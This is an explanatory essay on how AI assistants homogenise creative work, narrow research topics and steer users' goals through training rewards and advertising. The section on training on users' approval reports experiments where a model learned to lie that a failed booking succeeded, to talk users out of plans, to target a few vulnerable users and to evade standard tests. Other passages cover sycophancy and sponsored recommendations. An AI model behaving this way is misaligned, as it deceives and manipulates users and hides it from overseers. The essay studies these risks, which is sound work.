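The best-known early study is Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). They asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence adventure story. One group had no AI help, another could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Then 600 readers, who didn't know which writers had help, rated the stories. Stories from the group offered up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than those written without AI. The usefulness score included whether a story suited its audience and was publishable. Writers who had done poorly on a creativity test gained most, while the most creative gained almost nothing.

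The AI-assisted stories were also more alike. On a 100-point scale, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 with up to five. The unassisted stories spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases are about a tenth of their range. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using AI while fiction as a whole becomes narrower. Their participants wrote only one story each, so the experiment doesn't show whether the narrowing would grow as more writers followed that incentive.

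The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* describes a brainstorming experiment by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Among those who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas shared overlapping concepts, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas of people who didn't use ChatGPT were all unique. Across five experiments, ChatGPT significantly reduced the diversity of ideas in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons.

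These experiments don't separate having an idea from expressing it. Dong and Yakura (2026) separated the two in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain*, where 644 people wrote metaphors for experiences such as the most boring class they had ever sat through. Some wrote alone. Others received five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing. A third group invented their own metaphors, and GPT-4o then offered explanations of why the metaphors fitted.

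When GPT-4o supplied metaphors, their similarity to the average of the set was 0.036 higher than the 0.421 measured for native English speakers writing alone. When it supplied only explanations, the metaphors' similarity rose by 0.007, which could easily have been chance. The explanations did become more alike, so AI help made people's expression more uniform even where their ideas stayed varied. These results are encouraging for assistants that help with a goal the user already has, but less so for assistants that propose one.

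But people have little reason to prefer the kind of help that protects variety. Readers rated metaphors by people given AI ideas as more fitting and better explained than those by people writing alone. Novelty improved most among the weakest metaphors, and for non-native speakers it improved only there. Non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than native speakers' at first, but the difference became too small to detect once GPT-4o supplied the ideas.

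### Indian writers and Western suggestions

Average similarity doesn't show what a set of texts is converging on. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) also examined this in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. About half wrote alone, and the rest received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. The researchers hadn't told the model to favour any culture, yet its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

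The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay rose from 0.48 without AI suggestions to 0.54 with them. To see which group's writing had shifted more, Agarwal and colleagues compared essays when only one country's writers had used AI. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards unassisted American writing (d = 0.22) more than they moved American writing towards unassisted Indian writing (d = 0.12). A program trained to tell which country an essay came from was right for 90.6% of essays written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. For the emails, which contained few obvious clues such as the names of dishes, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

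The content of the essays changed too. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while those who had AI suggestions wrote more about family gatherings, gifts and happiness. The evidence that people chose different subjects is weak. Sushi appeared in three Indian essays written with AI and in none written without it, and 44% of Indians chose an Indian public figure with AI, compared with 54% without. Agarwal and colleagues call these samples too small for strong conclusions. Their main test also treats each pair of essays as a separate observation, although every essay belongs to dozens of pairs, so the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 is less certain than their statistics imply.

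This evidence is about style and detail rather than goals, but if the same model suggested how to spend a festival, it would probably default to Christmas too.

### Can better prompts or more models restore variety?

Models can produce a very diverse set of ideas if prompted to. Deng and colleagues asked 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions for ten fitness product ideas each, and sorted the ideas by kind of fitness, psychological need and product form. People covered 208 combinations of these categories and GPT-4o covered 89. When each session had to answer as a different ordinary person, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, GPT-4o also covered 208. It reached only 164 when the sessions answered as well-known fitness entrepreneurs, perhaps because the model associates such people with similar ideas.

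A second change made the sessions' ideas more diverse than people's. Each session listed short titles, made them bolder and more distinct, and then wrote out the ideas. In groups of 83, sessions with this procedure and an ordinary persona covered 240 combinations, compared with 196 for people. This approach worked best with newer models. But without a persona, the first ideas from ten GPT-5.6 Sol sessions covered about 4 of the 28 categories, compared with about 9 for GPT-4o and about 14 for people. Better models therefore won't necessarily give users more varied suggestions by default.

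An assistant that remembers a user's circumstances may get some of the benefit of a persona, since a beekeeper and a night-shift nurse would no longer start from the same prompt. Deng and colleagues didn't test this, nor did they test which ideas people would choose from the more varied sets.

Rewording a request is a less reliable way to get more varied ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from three companies for metaphors on 12 topics. Prompts that demanded originality spread out the metaphors' embeddings, but the effective number of different ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to about 4, an increase that could have been due to chance.

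Using several companies' models may not help much either, although Knowledge at Wharton quotes Meincke as saying it would be "foolish not to try five models". Across the 15 models Schaeffer and colleagues tested, 80.5% of the metaphors about time compared it to a river. *IDEAFix* (2026), a study of prompts meant to make models more creative, also found that ideas from different providers' models remained similar even when the prompts made individual ideas more novel. People may compare time to a river just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

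Ashkinaze, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) showed more than 800 people from over 40 countries example ideas from ChatGPT, from earlier participants or from both, and then asked for an idea of their own. Seeing many AI examples made the group's ideas more diverse, but didn't make individual ideas more creative. The comparison group had seen other people's ideas, whereas those in the story and metaphor experiments had seen none. AI suggestions may therefore add variety when people would otherwise copy a colleague, but reduce it when they would otherwise think alone.

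Narrowing might also persist after people stop using the tool. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 students did creative tasks over several days, some with ChatGPT and some without. When the ChatGPT group worked without it, on the seventh day and about a month later, their creativity fell back to its original level but their work remained unusually similar. The study was small, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

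### AI and the range of scientific topics

Evidence about research covers far more people, but it is harder to interpret. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences and identified 310,957 that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

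Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics in a sample of papers by embedding each paper and taking the distance from the average paper to the furthest one. The typical distance was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. They interpret this as a sign that researchers are crowding around popular problems instead of starting new fields.

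The 4.63% is a difference between two kinds of paper, not a drop in the number of topics science as a whole covers. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. Most of the AI in the study consisted of older methods for analysing data, such as support vector machines, which didn't suggest topics to anyone. The researchers describe their analysis of generative AI as preliminary.

The cause is uncertain too. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI and would publish more anyway. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage in output when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish its cause. The range may be narrower because scientists use AI where there is enough data for it to work. AI papers clustered in areas with plenty of data, and neither funding priorities nor a topic's earlier impact explained the pattern.

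AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, seems to have had the opposite effect. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compared proteins whose structures were unknown before AlphaFold with those whose structures were already known. Basic research on the first group rose by 15–40% relative to the second, but the paper found no similar shift in early drug development so far. This is better evidence about cause than a comparison of AI users with non-users, because it shows what changed when a particular tool arrived.

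AlphaFold made neglected proteins easier to study by supplying information about them, without recommending any. An assistant could likewise widen research by making unusual projects feasible, even if the projects it suggested were conventional.

### Research ideas from AI systems

The explicit suggestions do look narrow. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers and found four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each one. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked for a new idea. They then used one of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, to classify both the models' ideas and the human ones. Connecting separate lines of work was the aim of 12.1% of the human papers, compared with 47–64% of the models' ideas. Combining existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the human papers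 and 23–39% of the models' ideas.

Part of that difference may come from the task. Models were prompted to look for gaps across the papers provided, which encourages ideas that combine them, whereas the human researchers could draw on failed experiments, equipment and conversations. Chen and colleagues also compared models' first proposals with ideas that had already passed peer review. Even so, if all the students in a field asked for ideas this way, the field would probably get too many projects that combine two existing methods and too few that question an assumption.

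*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) found that as an AI system generated more ideas, a growing share repeated earlier ones, until the number of distinct ideas levelled off. Experts still judged its best ideas more novel than human researchers' ideas.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether such ideas live up to that promise. They recruited 43 researchers in language processing and randomly assigned each an idea from either an expert or a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher carried out the idea, which took 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the projects from 1 to 10, as other reviewers had earlier scored the ideas alone.

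| Measure | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. Researchers were assigned ideas at random, so differences between them are unlikely to explain this. The human ideas ended with slightly higher scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could have been chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also far weaker than the models of late 2026, which may propose ideas that hold up better.

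Someone picking from a list of suggestions has only the kind of information the earlier reviewers had. If a project looks better as a proposal than it turns out to be, an assistant that suggests it to 300 students spreads the same mistake across a whole field.

The people who did the work in this study picked a broad topic and then received an idea at random. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how the AI system had generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. A ranking program can narrow even a varied set of ideas, because laboratories that use the same ranking will all see the same few winners. The paper also mentions a proposal to feed the results of completed experiments back into idea generation. That could produce better suggestions, but it might also direct later users towards whatever had worked for earlier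 ones.

*AI in Science*, an economic analysis, treats human judgement as essential for weighing trade-offs, especially where data are sparse. That supports leaving the final choice to scientists, but none of these studies observed scientists choosing among AI proposals for their own research.

### Does narrowing wrong anyone who agreed to it?

Suppose all 80 students with similar projects approve of their choice. Their approval still falls short of informed endorsement, even though everything the assistant told them was true, because few of them knew how many others had received the same suggestion. That number matters to people who will compete for the same journals and jobs. Piotr might have stayed with earthworms if he had known. A novelist would also want to know that an assistant had offered the same twist to 500 other writers.

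For other goals, the number of people pursuing them doesn't matter. If an assistant persuades 10,000 people to call an old friend on Sunday, each gets as much from the call as they would if no one else were calling.

Narrowing can also harm people who never used the assistant. Suppose ten laboratories are looking for a treatment for the same disease, each with its own approach and a 20% chance of success. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Suppose an assistant then recommends one approach with a 30% chance of success, and all ten laboratories adopt it. Each laboratory's chance rises from 20% to 30%, but the patients' chance of getting a treatment falls from about 89% to 30%, because the approach works for every laboratory or for none. Every laboratory can reasonably endorse its new goal even though the patients have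 not endorsed it.

Real projects are rarely so closely linked, and overlap has benefits that this example leaves out. Hao and colleagues point out that concentrated attention can help scientists replicate findings and reach solid solutions to central problems. If an approach has flaws, ten laboratories are more likely to find them than one. A set of ideas can also be diverse because many of them are bad, and a field gains little from 300 unrelated projects that all fail.

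Sharing good ideas also helps people who have had less access to them. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a literature review, concludes that AI can be both a "creative equalizer" and a homogeniser. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, less creative writers caught up with more creative ones when they had help from GPT-4. A student whose supervisor is too busy to suggest anything may gain more from a conventional project than the field loses. That is a good reason not to withhold popular suggestions, but users don't all need to get the same one, since Deng and colleagues showed that a model can produce a much wider set on request.

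The Indian writers' case is different because the shared suggestions weren't clearly better. Diwali essays that mention gifts and happiness aren't an improvement on essays that describe the worship of Laxmi. Each writer could reject any phrase, but none could see that thousands of others were accepting the same ones. Only the company that runs the assistant can see that, so it is more responsible for the overall pattern than any individual user.

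## Examining what the system is trained and paid to achieve

Measuring how much an assistant influences people takes months of experiments, and by then the company may have replaced the version researchers tested. An evaluator who knows what developers reward a system for and how the company makes money can predict which way a new version is likely to push its users.

A system can learn to change people without anyone intending it. Suppose Marek loves writing songs and quite likes cooking, and his assistant's developer rewards it whenever a user takes up a suggestion. Marek rejects most song ideas because he wants the songs to be his own, but he takes up most recipes. If some of the assistant's replies happen to make him keener on cooking, he'll take up more suggestions in the following months, and training will make replies like those more common. The assistant's score rises because Marek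 has become easier to satisfy, though its suggestions are no better.

### A recommender that changes what people like

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using simulated users. At each step t, a recommender system's policy chooses a list of items to show a user, and the user picks one. A set of numbers, u_t, describes the user's preferences, and another set, x_t, describes the item they pick. The engagement score is

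r = u_t · x_t,

which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. If Marek's preferences are 0.8 for songwriting and 0.4 for cooking, a recipe, which is all cooking, scores 0.4.

In the simulation, preferences and items were directions on a circle. An item's score, r, was 1 if it pointed the same way as the user's preferences and −1 if it pointed the opposite way. The chance of picking an item was proportional to its share of the list multiplied by e^(βr), so β measured how consistently users picked what they liked. If a list contains equal numbers of two items, one scoring 1 and the other −1, the items a user picks have an average score of 0.76 when β is 1 and 0.999 when β is 4.

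Carroll and colleagues made β vary around the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a peak of 4 at 270°. The simulated users' choices were more predictable near 270°, so a policy could raise engagement by moving users towards it. It could do this by showing mostly one kind of item, because users expected future lists to resemble the current one and tended to adopt preferences that suited what they expected. Someone might similarly come to like the only café near their office.

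The researchers propose estimating such changes before a company releases a new policy:

1. Train a model on the lists that past users saw and the items they picked. The model estimates a user's preferences at each step and uses them to predict the next pick.
2. Give the model a real user's history and a list from the new policy, and simulate what the user would pick.
3. Add the list and the simulated pick to the history, and repeat.
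4. Average the estimated preferences over many simulated futures.

A variant uses people's later choices to estimate their initial preferences, then simulates how those preferences would have changed under another policy. This is useful because the old policy may already have shifted users' preferences, and a forward prediction would start from the shifted preferences.

### Measuring and penalising the shift

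Carroll and colleagues choose "safe shifts" in preferences that they are fairly willing to trust, and flag policies that depart far from them, without trying to define a good change. One crude safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is what they call natural preference shifts, which would ideally be the changes in someone who could see all the available content and fully control how their own preferences developed. Nobody can observe such a person, so the researchers substitute a user who receives random recommendations.

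The distance between the actual and safe preferences is

D = Σ E[x_t · u_t − x_t · s_t].

Here s_t stands for the safe preferences at step t, E for the expected value and Σ for the sum over all steps. The formula scores the items a person picked under the new policy by the preferences the person now has, then subtracts what the same items would have scored by the safe preferences.

Suppose that after a year with the assistant, Marek's preferences are 0.3 for songwriting and 0.9 for cooking. His natural preferences, the ones he would have had with random suggestions, are 0.7 for songwriting and 0.5 for cooking. A recipe now scores 0.9. It scores 0.4 by his initial preferences, a distance of 0.5, and 0.5 by his natural preferences, a distance of 0.4.

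Developers can then train a system to maximise engagement minus a penalty for both distances:

Σ E[x_t · u_t] − aD(initial) − bD(natural).

The numbers a and b set the size of the penalties. Each distance is the current score minus a safe score, so the expression equals (1 − a − b) times the current score, plus a times the initial score, plus b times the natural score. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three scores equally, so a and b are both one third.

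Suppose an idea for a song would have left Marek's preferences at 0.8 and 0.4. The idea would score 0.8 by his current preferences, 0.8 by his initial ones and 0.7 by his natural ones. The recipe scores higher on engagement alone, by 0.9 to 0.8, but the song scores higher when the three scores are added, by 2.3 to 1.8.

The table shows average totals over 1,000 simulated runs. A short-sighted policy maximises only the score for the next pick, while a long-term policy uses reinforcement learning to maximise the total.

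| Policy | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term policy produced the most engagement, but the items users picked scored −0.08 when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty raised that score to 6.21 and reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would accept it willingly. The short-sighted policy was only a partial remedy, since it pushed people in the same direction, though less strongly.

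These figures come from policies that the researchers trained and scored with full knowledge of how the users changed. A company would have to rely on a learned model of its users. When the researchers used such a model, it still ranked the penalised policies above the unpenalised ones, but it overestimated the harmful unpenalised long-term policy, scoring it at 2.05 by natural preferences when the true figure was −1.09. An evaluator could use a learned model to compare two versions of an assistant, but a positive score wouldn't be evidence that either is harmless.

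Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the system's incentive would lead it to shift users' preferences, and that not every real setting will be like this. Users started near 130° and drifted towards 80° with random recommendations, while the long-term policy moved them to 270°, where the reward was higher. The simulated users had to pick something from every list, and their preferences didn't depend on beliefs about the wider world. The learned model also had the advantage of more data from nearly random recommendations than most companies have. In half of its training data, the recommender showed an even mix of content 80% of the time. The simulation therefore shows how the incentive works, but not how often it affects real systems.

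### A baseline for goal suggestions

For an assistant, the items would be goals that users take up. An evaluator could ask people to rate a list of possible goals before they start, and again some months later. Suppose the goals people took up averaged 3 out of 10 at the start and average 8 now. A comparison group, whose assistant suggested goals at random, now rates those same goals at 4. The users' ratings are 5 points above their initial ratings and 4 points above the comparison group's, so little of the rise would have happened anyway.

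Random suggestions are a worse baseline for "no influence" with goals than with videos. A random choice from everything people pursue might yield falconry or Finnish grammar, and most users would soon ignore the suggestions. If the evaluator first removes unsuitable goals, the remaining list reflects the evaluator's idea of what suits people. Random suggestions can also influence users, since someone may come to love falconry after seeing it suggested. And what a person would have come to want without the assistant isn't necessarily good for them, as the problem of changing selves showed.

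A second comparison group could use an assistant that answers questions but never proposes anything. A third could receive suggestions based on an interview about what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people preferred a social media feed based on an interview 48% of the time and the baseline feed 29% of the time, and otherwise had no preference. People who filled in a structured form instead were split almost evenly. An interview seems to capture something that a form misses, although its questions can also suggest goals.

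Besides a recommender's usual record of clicks, any of these comparisons needs a log of the suggestions people saw and rejected, the goals they stated outside the app, and a record of what they later did. Carroll and colleagues' method also assumes a known rule linking preferences to choices. Such a rule is hard to write for goals because people may accept a suggestion out of politeness and never act on it.

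### Experiments on real feeds

Field experiments have changed the feeds of real social media users, but they measured political attitudes rather than goals. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes one by Gauthier and colleagues, who randomly assigned active users of X to a chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their political opinions became more conservative. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarisation (hostility towards the other political side).

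The platform's selection favoured conservative content and put political activists ahead of traditional news outlets. It also included posts from accounts that users didn't follow. A plausible reason for the one-way effect is that users follow some of those accounts and keep seeing their posts after returning to the chronological feed. If so, turning a system off doesn't reveal its effects, and an evaluator should compare new users who get the suggestions with new users who never have.

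Earlier experiments mostly found no effect. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, describes two that researchers ran on Facebook and Instagram and published in 2023. In one, people saw less content from politically like-minded sources, and in the other, they saw fewer reshared posts. Neither change reduced polarised attitudes.

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that such null results are weak evidence about society as a whole. These experiments compare people whose feeds changed with people whose feeds didn't. The comparison assumes that one person's feed doesn't affect another person's outcome, but people on a social network who see different posts also write and share different posts. *Counterfactual assessment* reports a consistent drop in the segregation of political debate under a chronological feed, visible only in an analysis of the whole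 network. Goal suggestions can spread in a similar way when a person tells friends about a new plan.

These experiments show that choosing content can sometimes shift what people think, but none tested whether a feed makes people easier to satisfy, as in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. That effect still needs a field test, which outsiders have trouble running. In another recent experiment on X, researchers moved hostile political posts up or down people's feeds without the company's help. They could compare their ranking with X's but had no direct access to X's algorithm.

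### Training on users' approval

Researchers have watched harmful influence emerge in language models during training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already been through safety training. Over several rounds, they let it talk to simulated users and trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

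In one set of conversations, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying but learned to talk people out of the trip, with questions like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" It couldn't book the ticket, so it got better ratings by changing what users wanted. This is very close to Marek's case.

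In another set of simulations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users became much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic because the users always had a good experience afterwards and so gave higher ratings.

In simulated therapy-like conversations, only 2% of users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and rewarded it for supporting their harmful wishes. The model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This is the most important result for an evaluator because a random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two of the harmful kind, and an average rating would hide them.

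Public tests didn't reveal the problem either. Scores for flattery and toxic language often barely changed after training, and in the 2% case they matched those of the original model. Mixing in safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The model's explanations were no more reliable. When it could reason privately before answering, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being.

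None of this required long-term planning by the assistant, since the conversations lasted only one or two turns. The users were simulated and the models were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the experiments can't show how common the behaviour is in products. But Williams and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues that found a similar effect with human raters, where training taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. They expect ratings from users to be riskier than ratings from paid annotators, because a model usually has no information about the annotator but can adapt to what a user reveals.

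In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Its routine tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off.

People's ratings may continue to push models toward flattery. Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated its answers more highly and were keener to use it again. The equivalent for goals would be an assistant that calls every business idea brilliant. But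 not every use of ratings has this effect. The preference model that Anthropic's researchers tested on disempowering answers did little to make them more common, so an evaluator has to examine the particular reward.

### Advertising and shopping inside assistants

How a company makes money can affect its AI system's suggestions even if training doesn't directly reward sales. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) compared several companies' official positions. The table gives those positions as of May 2026.

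| Product | Commercial feature | What the company says |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ads below answers on the Free and Go plans | Ads are labelled and don't influence answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below answers, based on the whole conversation | An "ad voice" explains why the ad is relevant |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and in some countries within the overview | Ads go through Google's existing auctions |
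| Meta AI | A shopping mode | Chats may personalise content and ads across Meta's platforms |
| Perplexity | Product cards and direct purchases | Advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | None | No ads and no unrequested product placements |

In January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", as The Hans India reported in *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. OpenAI announced the first American trial of ads on February 9 in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The trial keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics, and gives advertisers only aggregate figures. By the end of August, advertising was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

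The separation also seems to exist in the software. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that one system writes the reply while another searches for ads, so a fault in the advertising system doesn't delay the answer. A language model in the advertising system reads the conversation and suggests ads that might fit.

But this separation applies when ChatGPT answers, and influence can also enter earlier. Suppose the hotel receptionist asks how to feel better about work. The assistant could suggest retraining or a talk with her manager, but only retraining would attract advertisers, such as colleges. If OpenAI ever chose between versions of ChatGPT partly by revenue, that would favour the version that suggested retraining more often, even if no advertiser had influenced an answer directly. OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most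 helpful to the user, but only its training and release records could confirm that.

The way advertisers pay makes this more important. Since May, they have been able to pay per click (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). The help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes an auction that weighs bids by relevance, and campaigns that aim for results such as purchases. By August, most campaigns were billed per click or aimed for such results. A college usually bids more to reach someone who is close to enrolling, so OpenAI has a commercial interest in conversations that bring people to a decision.

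In the August announcement, OpenAI described people as arriving with "clear goals", but its examples included exploring a new hobby. It added that ChatGPT can help people frame a decision and establish criteria. Because criteria are requirements, an assistant that helps set them is helping to set the goal. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. These are useful signs that the ads don't annoy people, but they can't rule out steering, since people in the bookshop experiment valued the books a chatbot had promoted about as much as other participants valued theirs.

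*Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September, introduced a test of Sponsored Agents, in which someone who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. The user knows who is paying, so the arrangement passes a check for hidden influence. But a conversation gives the sponsor many more chances to influence the user's aims than a short ad does.

Personal agents can also handle the purchase. Wang quotes Mark Zuckerberg saying that 25% of Muse's active users shop with it. The founder of Instinct, a startup with a similar product, says that 40% of its users link a credit card within three weeks and that the average user spends about $1,300 a month through it. More than half of the transactions involve travel. These figures don't show that either product suggested the purchases, and saving money is also a common use. But a company that took a commission on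 that spending would earn more if its agent suggested a weekend trip to Rome instead of a weekend gardening at home.

Models will favour a sponsor when the business running them asks. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) re-examines a study by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models, when gently instructed to, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. Users could counter this with a short request, such as asking for a table. The most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. A table is less helpful for choosing a goal, because users often don't know which alternatives are missing from it.

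Qiu and Mei argue that advertising could influence people at four levels. It could place a product in an answer, change how an answer frames a subject, redirect what the user does next, or shape long-term preferences. They found that both companies and researchers concentrate on the first level. For example, *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) proposes a way to put marked ads inside an answer. Goal suggestions belong mostly to the last two levels, where users are least likely to notice an advertiser's influence.

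They define commercial influence as

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c).

The influence of a commercial intervention π is the probability that outcome x occurs for a user with preferences u in context c when π is in place, minus the probability when it isn't. If an assistant suggests nursing in 9% of comparable conversations with a college's sponsorship and in 4% without it, the influence is 5 percentage points. The baseline is the same assistant without the sponsorship, which is much easier to construct than Carroll and colleagues' natural preferences. But this comparison measures only the sponsorship's effect, and the unsponsored assistant may already steer people.

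### The "intention economy" and its critics

In 2024, Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge warned of an "intention economy", in which companies would use conversations to infer what people plan to do, influence those plans and sell them to the highest bidder, perhaps before people had made up their minds. In today's attention economy, companies sell advertisers access to people's time. The writer Doc Searls had earlier used "intention economy" for almost the opposite, a market in which customers say what they want and sellers compete to provide it.

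Parts of the warning describe existing products. In *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, Osmundson (2026) reports that ChatGPT's ad system interprets a user's intent over several turns and then runs an auction. But OpenAI sells ad space beside the conversation and says it doesn't share the conversation with advertisers. There is no public evidence that it changes people's plans to sell those plans.

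Search engines have sold ads based on people's intentions for decades, but someone who searches for "nursing courses" is already considering nursing. The receptionist told her assistant about her father's stroke and her reduced hours before she had thought of nursing, so the company could reach her earlier and with far more knowledge of what would influence her.

Advertising can also benefit users. Qiu and Mei point out that people have limited time and may be glad of a relevant product they would have missed. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI subscriptions, adds that advertising revenue helps pay for service quality. In the model, a cap on ads makes the service less irritating but also weakens the company's reason to improve it, so a stricter cap doesn't always help consumers. This is a good argument against banning ads outright, but a weaker defence of paid influence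 on goals, because the model measures the quality of the service, not whether people's aims remain their own.

Companies also risk losing customers if they push too hard. Siegler expects people to switch off an assistant that is too proactive, or whose suggestions seem "creepy". In the eight-week basic income experiment, people with the covertly persuasive chatbot were a little less willing to keep using it. This risk discourages only influence that people notice or dislike, so it would not deter companies from suggesting goals that users happily adopt. The intention economy argument is therefore convincing about companies' incentives, but its claim that they can profitably reshape people's plans still lacks evidence.

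### Records to request

A company's public promises seldom settle what its system is optimised for. An assessor should ask for the following:

1. **Rewards.** The company should list every signal it uses in training, its weight and the period it covers.
2. **Release decisions.** If a company tests 20 versions and releases the one that keeps most users, it has optimised for retention even if no reward mentions it. MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format* summarises OpenAI's advertising principles partly as "No Engagement Optimization". An assessor could ask whether that covers release tests and unprompted messages.
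3. **Training conversations.** Williams and colleagues found that tests on other conversations can miss behaviour that appears only with certain users. The assessor needs the highest-rated examples and those the company filtered out, grouped by the kind of user.
4. **Suggestion logs.** These should include the suggestions the system considered, their scores, which ones it showed and what the user did next. They are most useful if the company gives a small random group neutral or random suggestions.
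5. **Revenue for each kind of goal.** The assessor can compare this with how often the assistant suggests each goal. The records should cover commissions, staff bonuses and buyers who come through other firms. The Information, for instance, reported in *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* that advertisers can bid through those two companies' software.
6. **Data flows.** The company should show whether clicks and purchases ever reach the system that writes answers, and who else receives information about conversations. Jazlan and Vekaria (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, found that 17 of 20 popular chatbots shared information with at least one third party, and that three shared readable text from conversations.
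7. **Replays.** The assessor should be able to run the same conversations with and without any commercial instructions, to estimate the difference in Qiu and Mei's formula. Removing an instruction doesn't remove what a model learned in training, so the assessor also needs earlier versions of the model from before the company added a reward.

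## Designing and auditing goal suggestions

Even a developer with no reason to steer anyone has to decide whether and when an assistant should suggest a goal, and how to word the suggestion. Most research on these choices concerns writing, shopping and everyday chores, so applying it to a career or a thesis takes some guesswork.

### Whether to suggest a goal at all

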